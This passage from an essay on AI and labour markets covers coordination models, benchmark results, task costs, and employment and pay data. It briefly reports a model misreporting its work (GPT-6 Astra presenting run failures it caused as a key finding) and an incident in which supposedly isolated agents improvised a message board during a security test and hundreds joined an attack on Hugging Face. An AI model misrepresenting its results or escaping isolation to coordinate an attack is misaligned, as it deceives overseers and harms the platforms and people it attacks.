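competence = 2 / (1/average coding + 1/average writing).

A coder alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5. When the writers arrive, coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13, even though they are no better at coding. (Pay here is in multiples of what it costs to run one copy of the AI.)

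Coordination explains why everyone doesn't join one enormous firm. In a firm with m workers,

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(coordination − 1).

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor represents meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims. If coordination is below 1, these eventually outweigh the gain, and the best size for the firm is

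1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1.

Coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so they work in firms of six. The coordinators score 0.97, and adding one to each firm raises its best size to seven. Coordinators earn 2.41, nearly ten times the 0.25 that anyone can get by staying out of these firms, although they would come last in a test of coding or writing. If coordination exceeds 1, a bigger firm is always more productive.

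Human pay is this high partly because there are only six coders and six writers, even if firms want more. But a firm can run as many copies of the AI as it wants at a cost of 1 each.

### What happens to pay as AI improves

Firms in the example can sell to a main market that absorbs any amount or to a niche market that wants only a limited amount. Imas and colleagues calculate what people earn as different kinds of AI arrive:

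| Kind of AI | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators | Coders and writers employed | Coordinators employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 | 12 | 2 |
| Average human level at the tasks and at coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 | 12 | 2 |
| Better than every human at the tasks, average at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 | 12 | 2 |
| Average at the tasks, coordination above 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 | about 1 |
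| Superintelligent: better than every human at everything, coordination above 1 | 0.27 | none | 12 | 0 |

When AI reaches the average human level, each copy of it produces 4.9 units, while a person in a balanced team produces 13.8. Nobody loses their job, but AI firms supply so much that the price of the product falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and pay falls with it.

An AI that scores 12 at both tasks produces 35 units per copy, and the price drops to about 0.03. Coders and writers move to the niche market. Coordinators join the AI firms, where they earn 0.48, mostly for helping the copies work together. That pay depends on the AI being a poor coordinator. By the same formulas, if its coordination score rose from 0.78 to about 0.92, these firms would pay a coordinator less than 0.25, and she would leave while she was still better at coordinating than the AI.

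At the threshold of superintelligence, one giant AI firm supplies the main market and both coordinators are out of work. The niche is too small for a giant firm, so coders and writers can still compete there through comparative advantage, by accepting pay of 0.27, much less than an AI copy costs.

A coder's pay falls from 4.15 to 0.27, but the price of her firm's product falls roughly in proportion, so her pay buys about 14 units of it in every row. She is much poorer only when she buys things whose prices haven't fallen, which could include rent and food.

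### Gradual and sudden job losses

People in the table accept very low pay because they can get only 0.25 elsewhere. Imas and colleagues also try raising this outside option to 1, so that a person never costs less than a copy of the AI. The coordinators are then out of work from the start, and the coders and writers can lose their jobs in two ways.

If the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 and its skills improve from 3 to 3.4, job losses are gradual. In the niche market, a firm that employs both people and AI cuts its coders and writers from 4.6 to 2.4, then to none when the AI's skills reach about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) Those still employed earn 1 throughout.

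If the AI's skills stay at 4 and its coordination improves from 0.80, all twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until its coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point AI firms can produce more cheaply than human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

In both cases the AI is less competent than a balanced human team, which scores 5. It still displaces people because it can work in larger firms, so tests of individual skill could miss the danger entirely. The higher outside option also matters a great deal. People kept working alongside a superintelligence when their outside option was 0.25, but when it was 1 they lost their jobs to an AI with less than half a coder's coding skill. That is better for them if the 1 comes from a pension or a garden, and worse if it is only what they need to survive.

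### How far to trust the example

Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They call the output formula "a little 'ad hoc'". They describe only the point at which AI reaches superintelligence, not what happens to human employment if AI keeps improving. On their numbers, the niche probably wouldn't last long. Its workers earn 0.27 and can get 0.25 elsewhere, so they would leave if the price of their product fell another 7%.

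The human teams also benefit from the assumption that every copy of the AI has the same skills. If firms could instead run one AI with a coder's skills and another with a writer's, at the same cost and with average human coordination, a mixed team of AIs would reach a competence of 5, as people do. By the same formulas, human coders and writers would then earn about 0.94 instead of 2.90. Companies can already train specialised versions of their models, so this advantage looks fragile.

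There is better evidence that AI is weak at coordination, at least for now. In research that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Another source they cite implies that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40% to 60%, though this ignores the value of finishing sooner. They also describe an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents improvised a message board during a security test and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a coordination failure because the agents were acting on false beliefs instead of doing their assigned work. Yet hundreds of agents organised themselves without a human manager, which counts against the view that they will always need one.

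*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, finds that the failures in 1,642 runs of multi-agent AI systems match problems that every organisation has to solve. Human firms have developed managers, contracts and routines over centuries to deal with these problems. AI agents could adopt many of these solutions, or find others that suit them better.

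### Learning from a few local examples

A new employee soon learns which client hates phone calls and whose approval really matters, often from one or two incidents that nobody wrote down. AI models need far more examples, and Patel estimates that they need several thousand to a million times as much data as people do. If so, people could keep a comparative advantage in work where the lessons are local and soon out of date, even if AI could eventually learn anything.

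For example, suppose an AI needs $1,000 of compute to learn how a particular client likes things done, and a person needs $50 of working time. After that, each job costs $1 with the AI and $20 with the person. The person is cheaper for fewer than 50 jobs. If the AI's learning cost falls to $100, the person is cheaper for only one or two jobs. AI has a further advantage when thousands of offices need the same lesson, because it can learn the lesson once and share it with every copy, while each person has to learn it separately.

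*Learning on the Job* (2026) attributes AI's weakness to the way companies deploy it. The paper notes that developers rarely update a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, after release. As a remedy, it proposes a shared memory in which agents keep lessons from everyday feedback, such as whether a customer accepted a solution.

The newest tests suggest that agents learn only a little from experience. In the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents attempt 120 professional projects, each with five linked assignments, and must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the projects. Across all systems, feedback and a second try raised the pass rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents that act in physical settings, one practice task raised success on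 harder tasks from 8–10% to 28–40%. Practising on more tasks, up to six, did not consistently improve results further.

How someone teaches an AI makes a large difference. In *AhaBench*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught models a calculation and then tested them on new examples. One model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved 94% after seeing an explanation and working code, but only 6% after seeing just the question and answer. People might also struggle to work out a method from a single answer, so this doesn't prove that people learn better than AI. It does suggest that an expert who writes down her method can quickly lose most of her advantage over AI.

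Some local knowledge is harder to pass on because it depends on trust that one person has built with another. Knowing one client well is also little help in understanding the next, so an AI has to learn about each one separately. But part of people's advantage comes from being in the room when the AI isn't. Cameras and microphones could remove that part, unless privacy law forbids them.

### What law and legitimacy can protect

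People's advantages in spotting mistakes, coordinating teams and learning quickly all depend on weaknesses that AI companies are trying to fix. Other roles could stay human even if AI had no weaknesses. A court can hold a surgeon or a company director personally responsible. A city council can choose between a hospital and a school because residents elected it. An AI might predict what residents want better than the council and still have no right to decide. Settling conflicts between values is the most durable role that Catalini and colleagues describe, because people may disagree about the goal itself and there may be no correct answer to find.

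Legal protection doesn't necessarily create much work. Suppose the law requires a human signature on every AI-drafted contract, and there are 10,000 contracts a day. If each signature takes five seconds, two people can do the work. If the law also requires a 20-minute review of each contract, the work takes more than 400 people. The reviews would be expensive, and clients would soon question the need for them if reviewers hardly ever found a mistake.

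Competition between countries could also weaken such laws. Catalini and colleagues argue that if countries care more about staying ahead of rivals than about safety, each has a reason to relax its checks. Trammell similarly expects societies with AI-run institutions to outcompete the rest. Voters who want people to govern them may resist this pressure for longer than firms that only want fewer mistakes. But a country needs only a few hundred legislators, and a shareholder who directs an AI company lives on its profits rather than a wage.

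## What performance, employment and pay show so far

AI companies are trying to fix most of the AI weaknesses that still give people an advantage. Since late 2025, researchers have measured how fast those weaknesses are disappearing in paid work. Payroll records and surveys show what has happened to jobs and pay in the meantime.

### AI against people on real work

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay. The best agent at the time produced work that evaluators judged at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects. Newer models do much better.

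Scores like these test the looser reply but not the strict one, because the strict reply is compatible with machines being better at everything. The index also leaves out projects that require teamwork or discussion with the client, where people may outperform machines the longest.

Epoch AI has tried to automate its staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers gave AI several of his tasks, and it failed them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended this to other regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as an employee's work would be graded. In October the leading models met 65% of the criteria. In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.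 None of the six met the employee standard on any task.

Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can replace 65% of an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone has to notice a mistake like that, which takes much of the skill needed to run the experiment.

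Epoch's scores also understate progress because they exclude a task that AI can usually do. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. If a test drops each task that AI masters, people will always look necessary because only the tasks AI hasn't mastered remain.

Hong and colleagues found some support for the view that judgement is one of the harder things to automate. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer drew a simple one. If people keep an advantage in office work for a while, it will probably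 be in tasks that nobody can specify exactly in advance.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) compared Microsoft's diagnostic system with physicians on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both could ask questions and order tests. The AI diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, and the physicians about 20%. The physicians could not look anything up or ask a colleague, so the gap probably exaggerates the AI's lead in a real clinic.

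High test scores have not so far meant large economic effects. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, but Epoch AI noted that AI's economic impact remained muted.

### What a finished task costs

Under the hiring rule, an employer compares what people and machines cost per unit of finished work. Few of these studies report those costs. In Microsoft's study, the medical tests the AI ordered cost about 20% less per case than those the physicians ordered, but this comparison left out the cost of the physicians' time.

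AI companies charge by the *token*, a fragment of a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, a fifth less than the previous version, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). An attempt at a freelance project that reads a million tokens and writes 300,000 would therefore cost $20. In this example, the client also pays someone $30 to check the result and, if it isn't good enough, pays a freelancer $200 to do the project.

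| Share of attempts that succeed | Average cost of trying AI first | Most a freelancer can charge and still be cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $245 | $2,000 |
| 25% | $200 | $200 |
| 40% | $170 | $125 |
| 80% | $90 | $62.50 |

At last year's success rate, trying AI first would have wasted money. At a 40% success rate, it would save the client $30 a project, even though AI would still fail most of the time. The freelancer could win back all the work by charging less than $125. She would then still have work, as defenders of comparative advantage predict, but her pay would fall by more than a third.

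The ceiling can be much lower for work that AI does reliably. The newsletter Latent Space, whose writers tried GPT-6 Astra before its release, counts it among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". If such a model cost $6 an hour to run, a human engineer earning $60 an hour would have to do ten times as much work per hour to be as cheap.

Smith replies that AI will become too expensive for such jobs because it has more valuable uses, and there is some sign of this among the most expensive models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that paying for Fable 5.2 already isn't justified for many tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

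But a task that doesn't justify the cost of Fable 5.2 may go to a cheaper model instead of a person. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, $6 of work would cost 46 cents after one year and less than 4 cents after two. The newest AI can therefore stay expensive while any given ability gets cheaper, and most workers compete with the falling price of the abilities their jobs require. For example, a shortage of models that can prove theorems doesn't help a bookkeeper if last year's model can do the books.

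### Whether people still improve the AI's work

A person who is worse than the AI could still earn a wage by improving its work. Testing this requires comparing AI alone with AI assisted by a person, which most studies of AI at work don't do. In a 2024 forecasting experiment, for example, nearly a thousand people predicted future events, and those with an AI assistant were about a quarter more accurate. This result doesn't show whether people improved on the AI's own forecasts.

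*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them improved on the better one's results when people were stronger, but worsened them when the AI was stronger. In one experiment, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that involved making a decision.

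A trial with 50 physicians, also from 2024, found the same in medicine. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had access to GPT-4 mostly didn't use its better answers. These experiments used models that are now very old, and doctors may have since learned when to trust the AI. But the AI has also improved, which makes it harder for a person to improve on its answers, as some arithmetic shows.

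Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 diagnoses by an AI. She corrects 40% of its mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers.

| Right answers by AI alone | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Right answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 |

The doctor is equally good in every row. As the AI improves, she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. She could avoid doing harm by overruling it only when she is nearly certain, but in the last row even a perfect reviewer could add only 20 right answers.

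In chess, people working with computers could still beat computers alone for years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005 two amateurs running three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their better process for working with the machines. Engines have since become so strong that people can add very little. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over each move, nearly every top-level game is now a draw.

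In chess, humans could still improve an engine's play for at least eight years after engines surpassed them, but that benefit then mostly disappeared. People may remain useful for longer in other work, because a chess engine has complete information about the position and a fixed goal. A doctor may know something that isn't in the records, or may help a patient choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one. The evidence suggests that when people have no extra information and the goal is fixed, they stop improving the result once the AI is clearly stronger.

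### Young workers in exposed jobs

Total employment is not falling, as it would be if AI were already replacing people faster than other work could absorb them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at the firms covered rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

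Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where they mostly use it for help with tasks, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because high interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it.

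Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the patterns they found. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and when the researchers control for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. If a degree is a proxy for textbook knowledge, which AI reproduces well, this control removes part of AI's own effect. But the smaller estimate is better if the control instead accounts for other problems in the graduate job market, such as schooling lost to the pandemic.

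The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 percentage points in that sample but by only 2 in a large government survey. "Exposed" is also a loose term. Jed Kolko, who reviewed this research, told EconoFact (2026) that AI might automate an exposed task or help the person doing it.

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) checked the pattern against a national household survey. They scored, out of 100, how much of each occupation's work AI could do at successive stages, from before chatbots to today's agents. Over the three years to the first half of 2026, occupations whose scores rose more did not lose workers overall, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each 12-point rise in the score. Nothing similar happened between 2017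 and 2022.

The decline among young people fell mainly on workers without a college degree in office and customer service jobs, rather than on the programmers who appear in news stories. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions in the same occupations. This fits the Missing Junior Loop, in which AI takes over beginners' work while experts stay busy for now.

Other researchers dispute the link to AI. Dominski and colleagues list studies of Nordic government records that find little effect on young workers, and American studies that date the decline to before ChatGPT or attribute it to remote work. In their own data, controlling for remote work removes up to half of the decline. AI is probably part of the explanation, but nobody yet knows how large a part it plays.

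### What has happened to pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in the growth of inflation-adjusted base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, at any age. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in more exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure. These figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office work, so employers may have cut pay in ways the data don't capture.

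This fits poorly with the strict reply, at least in the short run. According to that reply, wages will adjust until everyone is worth hiring, but so far employers have hired fewer beginners instead of lowering wages. Salaries are slow to fall in most downturns, so this may only mean that the adjustment takes longer than three and a half years. Meanwhile, the people hurt are those who don't have a job yet. Many of them have found work elsewhere, since growth in less exposed jobs nearly made up for the losses and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

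The labour share is even less help in isolating AI's effect, because it was already declining in the United States for years before ChatGPT.

Claims that AI will raise average wages by a quarter or more come from simulations. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates how well workers' skills match the tasks in each occupation, using a survey that has followed the careers of a group of Americans since 1979. It then uses language models to predict whether AI will be able to *augment* each task, making everyone faster at it, *automate* it, or *simplify* it so that less skilled people can do it well.

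With moderate AI progress, average wages in the simulation end up 28% higher. Augmentation alone would add 22%, and automation 8%. Simplification would subtract 3%, because people learn less from easier work. Simplification also lets less skilled workers into jobs previously closed to them, so the pay gap between the best-paid and worst-paid tenths shrinks by 24%. Verbal skill loses the most value, while manual and mathematical skill keep their value best.

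Less skilled workers have been slower to take up AI, and when Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adopting it, the average gain falls from 28% to 0.3%. Inequality still falls by 15%. The simulation also assumes that AI can automate only 22.4% of tasks, so people always have plenty of work that machines can't do. It is a serious estimate of what AI might do over the next couple of decades if progress is moderate, but it can't show whether human work keeps its value after AGI.

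### Two readings of the evidence

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He calls AI a "normal technology", meaning that it is as transformative as the industrial revolution but, like electricity, must slowly be turned into useful products and change how organisations work. He expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, and would rethink his framework if AI began to improve itself so fast that the past was no longer a guide.

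He warns that people who expect AI to replace everyone may decide to get rich quickly, before their skills become worthless. If they are wrong, they will have wasted what he thinks may be the best time in history to build skills that complement AI.

The evidence so far fits Narayanan's argument, since total employment kept growing even as AI matched experts on GDPval. But his argument is mainly about speed. A change that takes thirty years gives people time to retrain, but it can still end with wages below the cost of living. Epoch's results also suggest how a slow process could speed up. A person still has to fix work that meets 65% of the criteria, but not work that meets all of them, so employers might hand over few tasks for years and then many within a short time.

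Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did. He also believes AI could easily do 95% of the job he held there as a junior staffer in the 1990s, which included writing short memos and tracking economic data. The other 5% included errands such as fetching the economist Joseph Stiglitz a new tie.

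Furman doesn't think AI could have replaced him as chair, because the chair spends the day in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. A junior analyst's job is more exposed because it consists of writing on a computer and emailing the result. He says the difference has nothing to do with his being cleverer by the time he was chair. He also thinks most junior staff at the National Economic Council are safer than even some senior economists at his old office, because they run meetings and build coalitions.

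Former colleagues criticized Furman's claim. Irwin (2026) reported in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* that veterans of economic policy warned of the risks of relying too much on AI. Furman separates what AI could do from what the council should let it do, because its junior staff learn by doing the work that AI would take over. His claim is also one person's estimate about an unusual office, and nobody has tested it.

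If Furman is right, the effect on jobs depends on demand. When ten people can do the work of 35, all 35 keep their jobs only if demand for economic advice grows to three and a half times its current level. A government might want that much, since it could use good analysis in many places that now get none. But the number of meetings with the president is limited, and if AI also does the extra analysis, only the meetings are left for people. Furman's reading fits the employment data better than the view that AI threatens all workers equally, because employment has weakened for beginners but not for experienced workers.

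### Why partial automation can't settle the question

All of these data come from an economy in which people still do most of the work. Theories with very different predictions about full automation can make similar predictions about such an economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, pay rises with automation and then collapses, while in Trammell's more hopeful cases it never stops rising. Both would predict steady or growing wages in 2026.

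Althoff and Reichardt's wage formula makes the problem concrete. They assume that AI does a task for 27% less than a worker would cost. Holding that saving fixed, and leaving out augmentation, simplification and differences between workers, the formula gives these results for automation alone:

| Share of tasks automated | Change in pay |
|---|---|
| 22.4% | +7% |
| 50% | +16% |
| 90% | +32% |
| 100% | no tasks left for people |

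Someone who tracked pay up to 90% would see it only rise. The formula can't give a wage for the last row because it assumes that employers never use a person for a task that AI can do. The dispute is about whether they would, and at what wage.

Bad news is just as hard to extrapolate. Young workers' troubles could be the first sign of a general collapse, or an ordinary disruption that ends when employers work out what work to give beginners. Even a collapse in wages can be temporary, as it is in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations.

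### What would be worth watching

The most direct test of the strict reply would be to study tasks that AI already does to a professional standard, such as Epoch's basic charts. If people are still paid to do some of that work a few years after AI reached that standard, researchers could see what they earn and why employers kept them. If firms always use cheaper models instead, that would count against Smith's argument, even if the best AI remained scarce.

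Trials comparing AI alone with AI working with a person, repeated on the same tasks for each new model, would show how quickly human help loses its value and in which jobs it remains useful. At present, such trials are published years after the models they test.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) track employment trends by age and exposure to AI, with monthly updates. An employment gap that spread to workers in their thirties would be a worse sign than a wider gap among people in their early twenties, because experience seems to protect people now. Tracking the young people whom employers didn't hire would also help. If they crowd into care work, restaurants and building sites, pay there should start to lag, even though AI can't do those jobs.

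Average wages need to be compared with rents and the prices of food and electricity, as well as with prices in general, because cheap software can keep the general price level down while necessities become more expensive. A lasting rise in the return on capital would also be a warning, for the reasons Caselli and Manning give. Another rise in benchmark scores would be much weaker evidence about wages unless it were reported with the cost of each finished task and the amount of human checking still required.
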